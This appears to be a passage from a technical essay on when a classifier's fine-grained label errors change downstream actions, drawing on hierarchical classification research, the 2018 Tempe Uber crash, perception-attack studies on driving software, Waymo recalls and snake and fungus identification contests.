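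Deng and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 kinds of object with a classifier that chose the right exact label only 41.5% of the time. When they required 90% accuracy, the method gave an exact label for 28% of pictures, a broader class for 55% and "entity" for 17%. A modern classifier would give exact answers far more often. When the researchers left a few classes, such as ambulances, out of the training pictures, the classifier still often chose a correct broader class for those objects.

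The most informative answer may not be the most useful one for a decision. If the three roadside labels were the only labels in the tree, the rule would answer "pole" at first and switch to "entity" when λ reached about 1.06. It would never answer "person", because that covers two of the three labels and so earns little reward. But the method also works with other rewards. If every answer that determines the car's action earned 1 and "entity" earned 0, the classifier would start with "person".

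### Adding a second network

*Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification* (Jain, Karthik and Gandhi, 2023) describes a "hierarchical ensemble" of two networks, one trained on exact labels and one on broader classes. The ensemble multiplies the first network's probability for each exact label by the second network's probability for the broader class containing it, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

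Suppose a second network gives the roadside shape 0.7 for "person" and 0.3 for "pole". The products are 0.12 for "pole", 0.245 for "pedestrian" and 0.175 for "cyclist". After rescaling, these become 0.22, 0.45 and 0.32, so the top label changes to "pedestrian".

Jain and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 1,010 species in 72 broader groups:

| Method | Wrong species | Average severity of a mistake |
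|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 36.44% | 2.39 |
| The same network, multiplied by its own category sums | 36.36% | 2.36 |
| Two networks | 35.33% | 2.15 |

Almost all the improvement came from the second network. Average severity over all the pictures also fell, from 0.87 to 0.76, so the improvement didn't come from adding mild mistakes. Choosing the label with the lowest expected distance from the true label in the label tree helped less. It reduced the ordinary network's severity only to 2.33 and left its error rate almost unchanged.

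The second network was most useful when exact labels were scarce. When only ten pictures of each species had exact labels but every picture had a broader label, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 33.3%. This approach suits a designer who can easily find people to label pictures "person" or "vehicle" but not people who can identify every type of vehicle.

Jain and colleagues proved that if the second network's top class is right, multiplying can't lower the probability of the correct exact label. If it's wrong, though, multiplying can replace a correct label with a wrong one. The products need their own calibration check. In the roadside example, the ensemble gives "person" a probability of 0.78, higher than either network does alone, which is justified only if the two networks provide independent evidence. Two networks trained on the same pictures probably share many of their mistakes.

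### Setting a limit on errors

Conformal methods use labelled examples to decide how cautious a system should be, and guarantee a limit on its average error even if the classifier is badly calibrated. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, improved one of these methods and tested it on CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 labels into 20 broader classes.

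For each picture, the system reports the top label, the broader class that contains it, or "anything", which amounts to no answer. It reports the label if the label's probability is above a threshold. If not, it reports the class if the summed probability of the labels in that class is above the threshold, and "anything" otherwise. A wrong label has a loss of 0.5 if its class is right and 1 if its class is wrong. A wrong class has a loss of 0.5, and "anything" has a loss of zero.

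The standard method, conformal risk control, sets the threshold using labelled pictures, 50 in this experiment. It assumes the next picture will have the worst possible loss, 1. For a limit of 10%, the losses on all 51 pictures can total at most 5.1, which leaves 4.1 for the 50 labelled ones. The method chooses the lowest threshold that keeps their total within 4.1.

The assumption about the next picture is usually too pessimistic, so some of the permitted error goes unused. Bai and Ramdas's correction uses more of it. With a 10% limit, the standard method had an average loss of 9.05%, and its answers covered 19.4 labels on average. After 500 rounds of the correction, the loss was 9.88% and the answers covered 17.0 labels. With a 2% limit, the answers still covered 51.6 of the 100 labels on average, so the system must often have answered "anything".

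The guarantee holds on average over the sets of labelled pictures and the new pictures that might have come up, not for each picture or each kind of object. If 5% of objects were pedestrians and the classifier got every one of them wrong, the system could still meet a 10% limit. Since a wrong class can have a loss of only 0.5, a 10% limit on loss allows up to 20% of answers to be in the wrong category. A designer who cares only about cross-category errors could define a loss that counts only those errors.

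The guarantee also assumes that the new pictures are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every order of the pictures is equally likely. If the fifty labelled pictures all show dry summer streets, the guarantee doesn't extend to snow. Fifty successive frames from one drive would be a poor choice too, since they are nearly identical. The classifier has to stay the same, so the designer would need to repeat the procedure after retraining it.

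Bai and Ramdas's system would not have helped with the roadside shape because it considers only the top label and the classes above it, so it could report "pole" or "anything" but never "person". Other conformal methods are more flexible. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) describes one version that gives a single class from the hierarchy and another that can combine several, which makes the answers narrower but harder to compute. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) also allows sets that mix exact labels with broader classes. Such a method might report "pole or person", and the decision module would then need an action that is acceptable for both.

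### Training on categories or on exact labels

If a decision needs only the coarse category, a designer could either train the network on categories directly or train it on exact labels and group its predictions afterwards.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, compared the two and found that exact labels usually worked better:

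| Task | Trained on categories | Trained on exact labels |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle (CIFAR-10) | 98.42% | 99.20% |
| 20 categories (CIFAR-100) | 85.04% | 85.05% |
| 10 categories of animal (CIFAR-100) | 81.42% | 83.44% |
| Dog or cat (ImageNet) | 92.68% | 94.67% |
| Fruit or vegetable (ImageNet) | 89.65% | 93.15% |

For animals and vehicles, training on exact labels instead of categories cut the errors by about half. In the three tasks with only two categories, a network trained on 40% of the pictures with exact labels did better than one trained on all the pictures with category labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that exact labels lead a network to learn more features. They used only the category of the network's top exact label, so they may have missed a further gain from adding up the probabilities of all the exact labels in each category.

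Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, did add them up, using much smaller networks, and found that exact labels don't always help. On handwritten Japanese characters, exact labels gave better results than category labels when there were few training pictures, but worse results when there were many. Across their experiments, exact labels tended to help networks with many parameters per training picture. Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had more than 200 per picture, which may be why exact labels helped it.

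Whether exact labels helped also depended on how the classes were grouped. When Pirovano and colleagues put cats and dogs in one category and cars and trucks in the other, exact labels never helped. A network can separate animals from vehicles without telling cats from dogs, so the exact labels made it learn distinctions it didn't need. Exact labels helped consistently when they grouped cats with trucks and dogs with cars, because the network had to learn most of the distinctions between the four classes anyway.

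Categories based on actions can mix very different things, such as trees and walls, so exact labels might be especially useful for them. But Pirovano and colleagues did not test state-of-the-art networks, and nobody has shown that the pattern they found holds for the large networks in current vehicles.

A network trained on exact labels can regroup them for each manoeuvre, for example by separating buses from cars when the driver wants to overtake, which a network trained only on "vehicle" can't do. However, the coarser network can't pass a wrong "van" label to another part of the system, because it never produces that label.

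### Withholding a doubtful answer

A classifier can also decline to answer, as cheque readers do when they pass a cheque to a person. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for no answer. *When in Doubt, Summon the Titans* (2021) explains that the best rule is then to withhold the answer when the highest class probability is 1 − c or less. If c is 0.1, the classifier should answer only when that probability is above 90%.

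Adding up the probabilities within each category first can avoid some unnecessary refusals. If c is 0.5, the classifier should withhold the label "pole" at 0.40, but it can report the category "person" at 0.60. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) combines the two approaches by letting a classifier fall back on a broader class, discarding only as much detail as necessary.

This rule also depends on calibrated probabilities. *Learn then Test* (2021) instead chooses the threshold from labelled examples. In a test on ImageNet, the chosen threshold was meant to have a 90% chance of keeping the error rate among the answers given below 15%. The limit again holds only for images like those in the examples.

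Withholding answers can remove many errors, but it usually removes correct answers too. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2024). On one set of pictures, 30% of which they had rotated, recoloured or made noisy, an old network, AlexNet, was right on 59.2% and wrong on 40.8%. One of the strictest methods reduced wrong answers to 13.9% of all pictures and correct answers to 33.7%. The classifier gave no answer for more than half the pictures, and about 29% of the answers it did give were wrong.

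Their best result came not from pictures but from sensor readings of an air and oil system, where one check cut wrong answers from 12.57% to 0.13%. Over 99% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. On the same data, a fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 withheld almost nothing, because the classifier was confident even when it was wrong. An attacker can also cause this misplaced confidence, even in some networks trained to resist attacks.

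The decision module needs a rule for when the classifier withholds its answer. In the earlier formula, "unknown" becomes another value of the category c(ŷ), and f must assign an action to it. If the module treats "unknown" as "nothing there", withholding an uncertain "pedestrian" label has the same effect as missing the pedestrian. The detector should therefore pass on the object's position even when it withholds the label.

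A car can often collect more images before it has to act on an uncertain classification. A car travelling at 14 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop. If the object is 40 metres ahead, the car has almost two seconds to collect more images or consult a second classifier before it must brake. Zoppi and colleagues suggest that a system that can't classify a traffic sign confidently could check GPS data or ask the driver to take over, and that a pedestrian detector that withholds an answer could trigger emergency braking.

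If the classifier withholds too many answers, the car will keep braking unnecessarily. On a railway, several missing answers in a row can put the equipment into a safe state, which usually means stopping it. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its decision module needs a way to keep it flying safely without an answer from the classifier.

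## Road vehicles: when the fine label reaches the action by another path

The third premise of the insulation argument is that the fine label reaches the action by no other path. Driving software often breaks this premise when it decides whether to brake. A car should avoid hitting any obstacle, whether it is a van, a cyclist or a fallen tree, but many obstacles move, and the car has to brake for where an object will be when the car gets there. The software therefore first predicts where each object will go, and it often uses the label to do so.

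Suppose something is in the next lane, 40 metres ahead. A car will probably stay in its lane, but a pedestrian may well cross. In the earlier formula, action = f(c(ŷ), z), the predicted path is part of z. If the label helps determine that path, a wrong label can change z even when the coarse category is right.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with an Uber employee at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before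 the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away, and tracked her until the crash, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

The software could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that label and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from the person's observed speed as long as the label stayed "pedestrian".

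When a label changed, the software discarded the tracking history. This matters because a single position doesn't show whether an object is moving. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 5.6 metres in four seconds, which would be obvious from four seconds of positions, but the software kept starting again with one:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
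| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

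At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

The car still didn't brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software was to check the hazard while the human operator had a chance to take over. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the hardest braking the software allowed could not have prevented the collision. Uber had designed the software to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually in that situation, rather than brake hard to soften the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

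An earlier correct prediction would have left the car enough room to stop. 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, building up to that at 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. When the software predicted a collision, the car had only about 22 metres left.

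The car should have avoided the object under every label in the table. "Vehicle", "bicycle", "other" and "pedestrian" all belong to one coarse category when a car is deciding whether to avoid something in its path, so these were within-category errors. The car still failed to avoid the object because the label also determined the object's predicted path, and none of the predicted paths crossed the car's lane until it was too late.

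The constant relabelling was only part of the problem. The software kept the label "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact and still predicted that the woman would move along the left lane. A steady label would have preserved her tracking history, but the goal that came with a wrong label could still have led the software to predict the wrong direction.

### What else went wrong

NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the labels, as the probable cause of the crash. It found that her phone had distracted her. Records showed that she was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

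The NTSB also listed several contributing causes. Uber had not adequately assessed the risks of its tests, supervised its operators or guarded against their complacency. The pedestrian, whose blood contained methamphetamine, crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee the testing of automated vehicles. Uber's software did not account for jaywalking, although its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block.

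The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system switched on, for 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo's system also had to recognise a pedestrian. But an error in Uber's labels could not have affected Volvo's system, so it would have given the car a second, independent chance to brake.

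Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. When it ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version, it found that the car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. However, the later version also labelled the woman correctly, from about 88 metres away, so the test doesn't show whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough if the labels had still been wrong.

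### Changing only the label

In Tempe, the wrong labels, the lost history and the braking delay acted together. Man, Muller and colleagues changed only the label in *Evaluating Perception Attacks on Prediction and Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*. They ran Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator. Another vehicle drove straight ahead in the adjacent lane, slightly in front of Apollo's car. Their tool intercepted the messages between Apollo's components and changed that vehicle's label to "pedestrian", without altering its position or speed.

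Apollo's car slowed down even though the other vehicle never left its lane. The researchers ran the simulation ten times on each of five maps, which included highways and city streets, and got similar results.

They traced the cause to how Apollo predicts motion. It uses separate procedures for vehicles and pedestrians because vehicles tend to move fast and follow lanes, while pedestrians are slower and freer to change direction. The vehicle model learned only from vehicles. After the relabelling, Apollo sent the vehicle's movements to the pedestrian model, which predicted a wandering path into the next lane. Autoware, another driving system, also uses separate procedures for different classes.

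This work is only a two-page poster, which gives no figure for how much the car slowed and covers one kind of wrong label in one traffic situation. But because the researchers changed only the label, it is clearer evidence than the Tempe crash that a label can affect a car's speed through motion prediction. The error was also in the opposite direction, since Apollo's car braked for a crossing that never happened, whereas Uber's failed to brake for a real one.

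Neither case shows that mistaking a van for a car would matter. Both systems already used fairly coarse categories, since Apollo sends all vehicles to the vehicle model and Uber's software had a single label for them. A designer can restore insulation by making every component that reads the label, not just the one that chooses the action, treat the confused labels alike. That may require narrower categories. Buses stop at bus stops, for example, so separating them from cars can help a component that predicts motion, even when the component that keeps a safe distance doesn't need the distinction.

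### Predicting motion without names

Another solution is to predict motion without using labels. *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides the area around a car into squares 25 centimetres wide. Its networks take five lidar scans, spread over 0.8 seconds, and predict how far the contents of each square will move. This can work even for kinds of object absent from the training data, which an ordinary detector may fail to recognise.

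The predictions are least accurate for fast objects. For objects moving faster than 5 metres per second, the version trained without human annotations had an average error of 2.18 metres over one second, compared with 1.20 metres for a version trained on complete annotations of what could move and what was background. The best network in the comparison, which was trained on recorded movements, had an error of 0.75 metres. That network also predicts motion square by square, so the difference probably comes more from the training data than from the lack of object names.

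One second is also a short time on the road. Uber's car needed more than two seconds' warning to stop. The networks predict half a second ahead, and the researchers extended those predictions in a straight line to cover a full second. Over longer periods, an object's current motion is a less reliable guide to where it will go, and it probably helps more to know what the object is.

Most of these networks still use some categories. The versions that learned from human annotations sort the squares into background and things that can move, and set the predicted motion of background to zero. The version with the fewest annotations recognised only 76% of the squares that contained something movable. If it classified a pedestrian as background, it would predict that the pedestrian would stay still, as Uber's software did with "other" objects.

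### Using the probabilities of several labels

Man and colleagues suggested combining the paths predicted for different labels, weighting each path by the classifier's confidence in its label. Suppose an object is a bicycle with probability 0.6 and a pedestrian with probability 0.4. The bicycle model predicts that it will continue along the left lane, and the pedestrian model predicts that it will cross. Software that uses only the top label would leave out the crossing, but the weighted method gives the planner both paths and assigns the crossing a 40% probability.

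The planner has to keep the two paths separate, because averaging them would produce a path partly across the road that neither a cyclist nor a pedestrian is likely to take.

Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* that most methods for predicting motion used only the most likely class. They built a predictor, HAICU, that uses the probabilities of all the classes.

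Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, compared HAICU with Trajectron++, a predictor with the same core that doesn't receive the probabilities. Each made five predictions for every object, and the researchers measured how far the best of the five was from the real path. They also tested a much simpler method, which assumes that every object will keep its current speed and direction. On data with realistic class probabilities, the average errors were:

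| Method | Over 3 seconds | Over 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| HAICU (uses class probabilities) | 0.63 m | 5.00 m |
| Trajectron++ (does not) | 0.72 m | 5.62 m |
| Constant speed and direction | 1.29 m | 5.17 m |

The probabilities reduced the error by about an eighth over three seconds. Over eight seconds, HAICU was only slightly better than assuming that nothing would change.

Shah and colleagues also used the predictors to guide a simulated car, and they report that HAICU handled complex traffic better. But nuPlan, the dataset for the driving test, has no uncertainty about classes, so the test couldn't show HAICU's main advantage or how much the probabilities would help when the car's classifier is uncertain.

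The planner in this study must keep collision risk low in every future it considers, not just on average. An unlikely crossing would therefore still restrict where the car could go. This is safer when the top label is wrong, but the car will often leave room for movements that never happen. The approach also depends on well-calibrated predictions. In one example, the car drove smoothly with HAICU but swerved sharply with Trajectron++ to avoid places where other vehicles were predicted to be.

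Weighting the labels helps only if the right label gets some probability. In Tempe, the software would still have needed to keep the woman's tracking history to see that she was crossing.

### Checking whether an object moves like its label

Motion can also help to catch a wrong label. If an object labelled as a pedestrian is moving at 60 km/h along a traffic lane, the label is almost certainly wrong. PercepGuard, a system for self-driving cars, compares an object's label with its movement across the camera image. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, points out that both the label and the movement come from the same camera, so whatever corrupts one may corrupt the other.

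Reifschneider's own version, for guarding ports, takes a boat's label from a camera and its movement from radar. It sets limits for each kind of boat, based on how ordinary boats of that kind move, and raises an alarm if a boat exceeds them. To test it, Reifschneider used recorded tracks of real boats in place of radar measurements and replaced the last part of each track with a simulated attack on the port.

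The results depended heavily on which aspect of the motion the system checked. Among boats labelled as recreational that headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots, a limit on speed alone caught 12%, while a limit on how fast they approached the port caught 94% to 95%. Many recreational boats travel at that speed, but few head directly towards a port installation while doing so.

Using both limits gave false alarms for 4.9% of ordinary boats and 12.3% of ordinary recreational boats. A port may be able to investigate one recreational boat in eight, but a car that passes hundreds of other road users in an hour could not brake for a similar share of them. The car would need stronger evidence before raising an alarm, so it would miss more wrong labels.

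A mismatch also shows only that something is wrong with the label, not what the object is. In Tempe, a walking pace would not have ruled out the label "bicycle", though sideways movement across the lanes might have. To detect that movement, the software would have needed the tracking history it kept discarding.

### Watching what other drivers do

A human driver who sees several cars ahead swerve around the same spot will expect an obstruction there, even without seeing it. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, programmed rules of this kind into a simulated car. If at least two vehicles change lanes at about the same place within 20 seconds, with no junction nearby to explain it, the software infers that something is blocking the lane, without needing a label for the obstruction or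 even an image of it.

In four recordings with a stopped vehicle blocking the road, the car's ordinary detector found the obstruction in 23% to 93% of the images. With the added rules, the figure was 100% in all four. But the researchers tested the rules only on images where the rules applied, and in these recordings the other cars always changed lanes together. Every image also contained an obstruction, so the test could not have revealed false alarms.

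A second test used animals that the detector had never seen in training. To save computing time, the software applied the rules only when the vision network was unusually uncertain. The detector alone found none of the animals, but with the rules the car found them in 29% of the relevant images in one simulated town and 33% in another, with no false alarms.

The researchers also used other vehicles' behaviour to correct traffic-light labels. If a stream of cars is crossing the junction from the side, for example, the light ahead is probably red. With the rules always active, accuracy improved in all eight recordings, from 26% to 81% in one but only from 35% to 41% in another.

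This method works best in dense traffic. The first car to reach an obstruction has no other car to follow, and on an empty road at night the rules would have no traffic to use as input.

### When no label separates the layers

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash label by label because Uber's software recorded how it classified the woman at each moment. A driving system trained end to end may leave no such record, because its parts exchange learned lists of numbers instead of labels. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes it hard to work out how a disturbance in the image affects the decision.

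Sahu and colleagues tested two end-to-end driving systems in a simulator by disturbing their camera images, for example with blur, and leaving the other sensors alone. They scored each drive by the share of the route completed, reduced for collisions and traffic violations. One system, Transfuser, scored 100 with clear images and almost zero when every image was blurred. Blurring about two images a second cut its score to 36.

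The other system, Interfuser, has a separate safety controller that limits what the car may do. With the same occasional blurring it scored 70, but with constant blurring it did almost as badly as Transfuser. Even with clear images it scored only 74, because it drove slowly, made unnecessary stops and ran out of time. The researchers used a single route of about 1.1 kilometres, and Interfuser sometimes scored better with disturbed images than with clear ones, so small differences in score mean little.

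These disturbances affected whole images. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) studied how individual objects affect Alpamayo 1, an end-to-end driving model from Nvidia. They used image-editing software to remove one object at a time from 210 street scenes, filling the gap with realistic background, and measured how far the model's planned path moved.

Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Larger objects tended to affect the path more. Some results were strange. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket, and in another, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road affected the path more than one stepping in front of the car.

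The model's output is partly random, which makes such cases hard to interpret. When the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds, fewer than 6% of the objects kept the same rank within their scene, and only about 40% of those in the top three stayed there. The tennis racket's rank may therefore be partly due to chance. The model also received only one image, from the front camera, whereas it normally uses several cameras.

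Panda and colleagues then checked whether the model had named the objects internally, using a technique that reads word predictions from a language model's intermediate layers. If the model had identified a bus, removing the bus should have made the word "bus" less likely. The differences were tiny, and for some classes, including buses, the word became more likely. The researchers concluded that the model represents the layout of the scene and the relations between things rather than named categories.

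That conclusion may be too strong. The technique comes from research on language models, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not suit a driving model. Alpamayo could store the difference between a bus and a car in a form that doesn't correspond to any word. Removing a bus changed the internal numbers in its later layers much more than removing a car did, although this could be because a bus is bigger.

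The insulation argument doesn't directly apply to a system without labels, but a tester can still check whether the planned path stays the same when a van in the image is replaced with a car of the same size in the same place. Panda and colleagues removed objects rather than swapping them, but similar image editing could make the swap. The tester would have to repeat each run many times to separate the effect of the swap from the model's randomness, and would need an outside standard, such as traffic law, to decide which swaps should leave the path unchanged.

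## Similar things that call for different actions

A van and a car of the same size look alike and usually call for the same action, so a driving system can often confuse them without harm. A plastic bag and a rock can also look alike from a distance, but a car can drive over the bag and has to avoid the rock. Classifiers tend to confuse things that look alike, so when lookalikes call for different actions, the most common errors are the ones that change the action.

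The main limit on insulation is that similar things can call for different actions. Only a fifth of the errors crossed a boundary in the earlier example of a car following other vehicles, but every error crosses one when a classifier only has to tell bags from rocks.

### A speed limit changed with tape

Each speed limit calls for its own speed, so a car that obeys signs needs a separate coarse category for every limit, just as a bank does for every sum on a cheque. Signs for very different limits can look almost identical. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee reported that they had stuck about 2 inches of black electrical tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3, and that the camera in a 2016 Tesla then read the limit as 85 mph.

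They had started with four stickers designed to fool a classifier of their own, then used fewer and fewer until a single strip of tape was enough. Many people who saw the sign didn't notice the change.

The car showed the wrong limit on the driver's display, but the error could also affect the car's speed. A feature called Speed Assist let the driver set the cruise control to the detected limit by double-tapping a lever. When the testers did this, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and they braked well before it reached that speed. Without Speed Assist, the car would have displayed the same wrong limit and kept its speed.

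The researchers had first worked on stop signs, and their stickers made a webcam classifier label one "Added Lane". They switched to speed limits because cars at the time didn't brake for stop signs automatically. Misreading a stop sign left the car's behaviour unchanged only because no automatic decision depended on it.

The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) pointed out that 85 mph limits are uncommon. A car that checked the sign against a map or the type of road could have rejected the 85 mph reading. But the same check might well have accepted 45 mph, which is how McAfee's own classifier read a 35 mph sign with stickers on it.

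The Tesla test used old equipment. A 2020 car with a newer camera from the same supplier, Mobileye, did not make the same error, though McAfee tested it only briefly. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. McAfee also caused the error deliberately, with tape, but the detector in *YOLO-APD* confused speed limits without any.

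### What went wrong in Waymo's recalls

Recalls show how driving systems fail on real roads. A company that recalls vehicles in the United States files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo filed the five reports described here between 2024 and July 2026. In all five, it left the cause field blank or marked it "not reported", so a reader must infer the cause from the description of the defect.

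The first concerns a wooden utility pole. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it hit the pole. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, the company listed four conditions that together could lead to such a crash:

1. The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driving surface.
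2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests a rating of how much harm a collision would do. This is close to a coarse category, because it describes what matters for the action instead of naming the object. The software could have recognised the pole as a pole and still scored it too low. So the error crossed a boundary between coarse categories, whether or not the fine label was right.

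Waymo changed both the software and the map. A hard road edge on the map keeps the car away from the pole even if the score is wrong, but a map can only do this for permanent objects.

The second recall covers 1,212 vehicles and concerns chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told it about nine more. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object "or" how it responded to the detection. Missing a thin chain across a driveway, which is easy to do, is a different failure from mistaking it for something harmless. The report doesn't give enough detail to tell which happened.

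The school bus recall of December 2025 is clearer evidence of a problem in how the cars responded. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on too early. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had also designed them to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The software sometimes determined that the car was obstructing the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car.

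In one incident that NHTSA described, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, past its extended stop arm and near students who were getting off. A more accurate label would not have prevented this kind of error, because the car had already responded to the bus correctly. The fault appeared after Waymo changed how its software predicts other road users' intentions.

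The two rules also group buses differently. Mistaking a school bus for a city bus is an error within one category if the car is only trying not to obstruct a bus, but an error between categories if the car has to decide whether to stop for flashing lights. Even the correct label "school bus" isn't enough to make that decision, because the car may pass the bus when its lights are off and its stop arm is folded.

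Waymo finished updating the affected cars in November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after that. The recall report may therefore have explained only some of them.

A Waymo car's response was also at fault on a flooded road in April 2026. The empty car, on a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described the defect as slowing without stopping. The car had correctly detected the possible danger, but the similarity between shallow and deep water may still have contributed. The two can look the same from the surface, and slowing down is a sensible response to shallow water. Waymo didn't explain why the car kept going. As an interim remedy, it restricted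 driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

A Waymo recall over freeway construction zones involved both kinds of failure. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" not recognising the construction zone. The remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

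Waymo finished installing that remedy in June, but its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no final fix, so it kept the cars off freeways.

The other recall that day followed a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. That suggests the software lost track of an instruction rather than misidentified the officer.

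These recalls are therefore weaker evidence about lookalikes than a list of collisions might suggest. Only the utility pole report clearly describes the perception system misjudging an object it had detected, and Waymo doesn't say what, if anything, the software mistook the pole for.

### Snakes and their mimics

Some harmless snakes have evolved to look like venomous ones. A classifier that confuses the two could affect whether someone who has been bitten gets treatment.

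*Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024* (Picek, Hrúz and Durso, 2024) describes a contest to identify snakes from photographs. The training pictures covered 1,784 species, and the test pictures came from India, Central America and southern Africa. Central America has many venomous coral snakes and harmless mimics, and people and AI systems often confuse the two. A green tree snake from southern Africa also looks like the deadly boomslang.

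FungiCLEF, a related contest, uses photographs of fungi. Picek, Šulc and Matas (2024), in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, explain that many species look alike even when they are not closely related. Both contests charged more for dangerous mistakes than for harmless ones:

| Mistake | Cost in SnakeCLEF | Cost in FungiCLEF |
|---|---|---|
| One harmless species for another | 1 | 0 |
| A harmless species for a dangerous one | 2 | 1 |
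| One dangerous species for another | 2 | 0 |
| A dangerous species for a harmless one | 5 | 100 |

The penalties in the FungiCLEF contest match the idea of insulation exactly. Someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom needs to know only whether it is poisonous, so confusing two edible species or two poisonous ones carries no penalty. A separate part of the contest scored identification of the exact species.

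SnakeCLEF also penalized errors within each group. According to ImageCLEF, which published the rules, the organisers justified the unequal penalties by assuming a universal antivenom that works for every venomous bite and does not harm a healthy person. With such an antivenom, a doctor would only need to know whether the snake was venomous to choose a treatment. When different snakes require different antivenoms, the doctor needs finer categories, and confusing two venomous species can also be a cross-category error.

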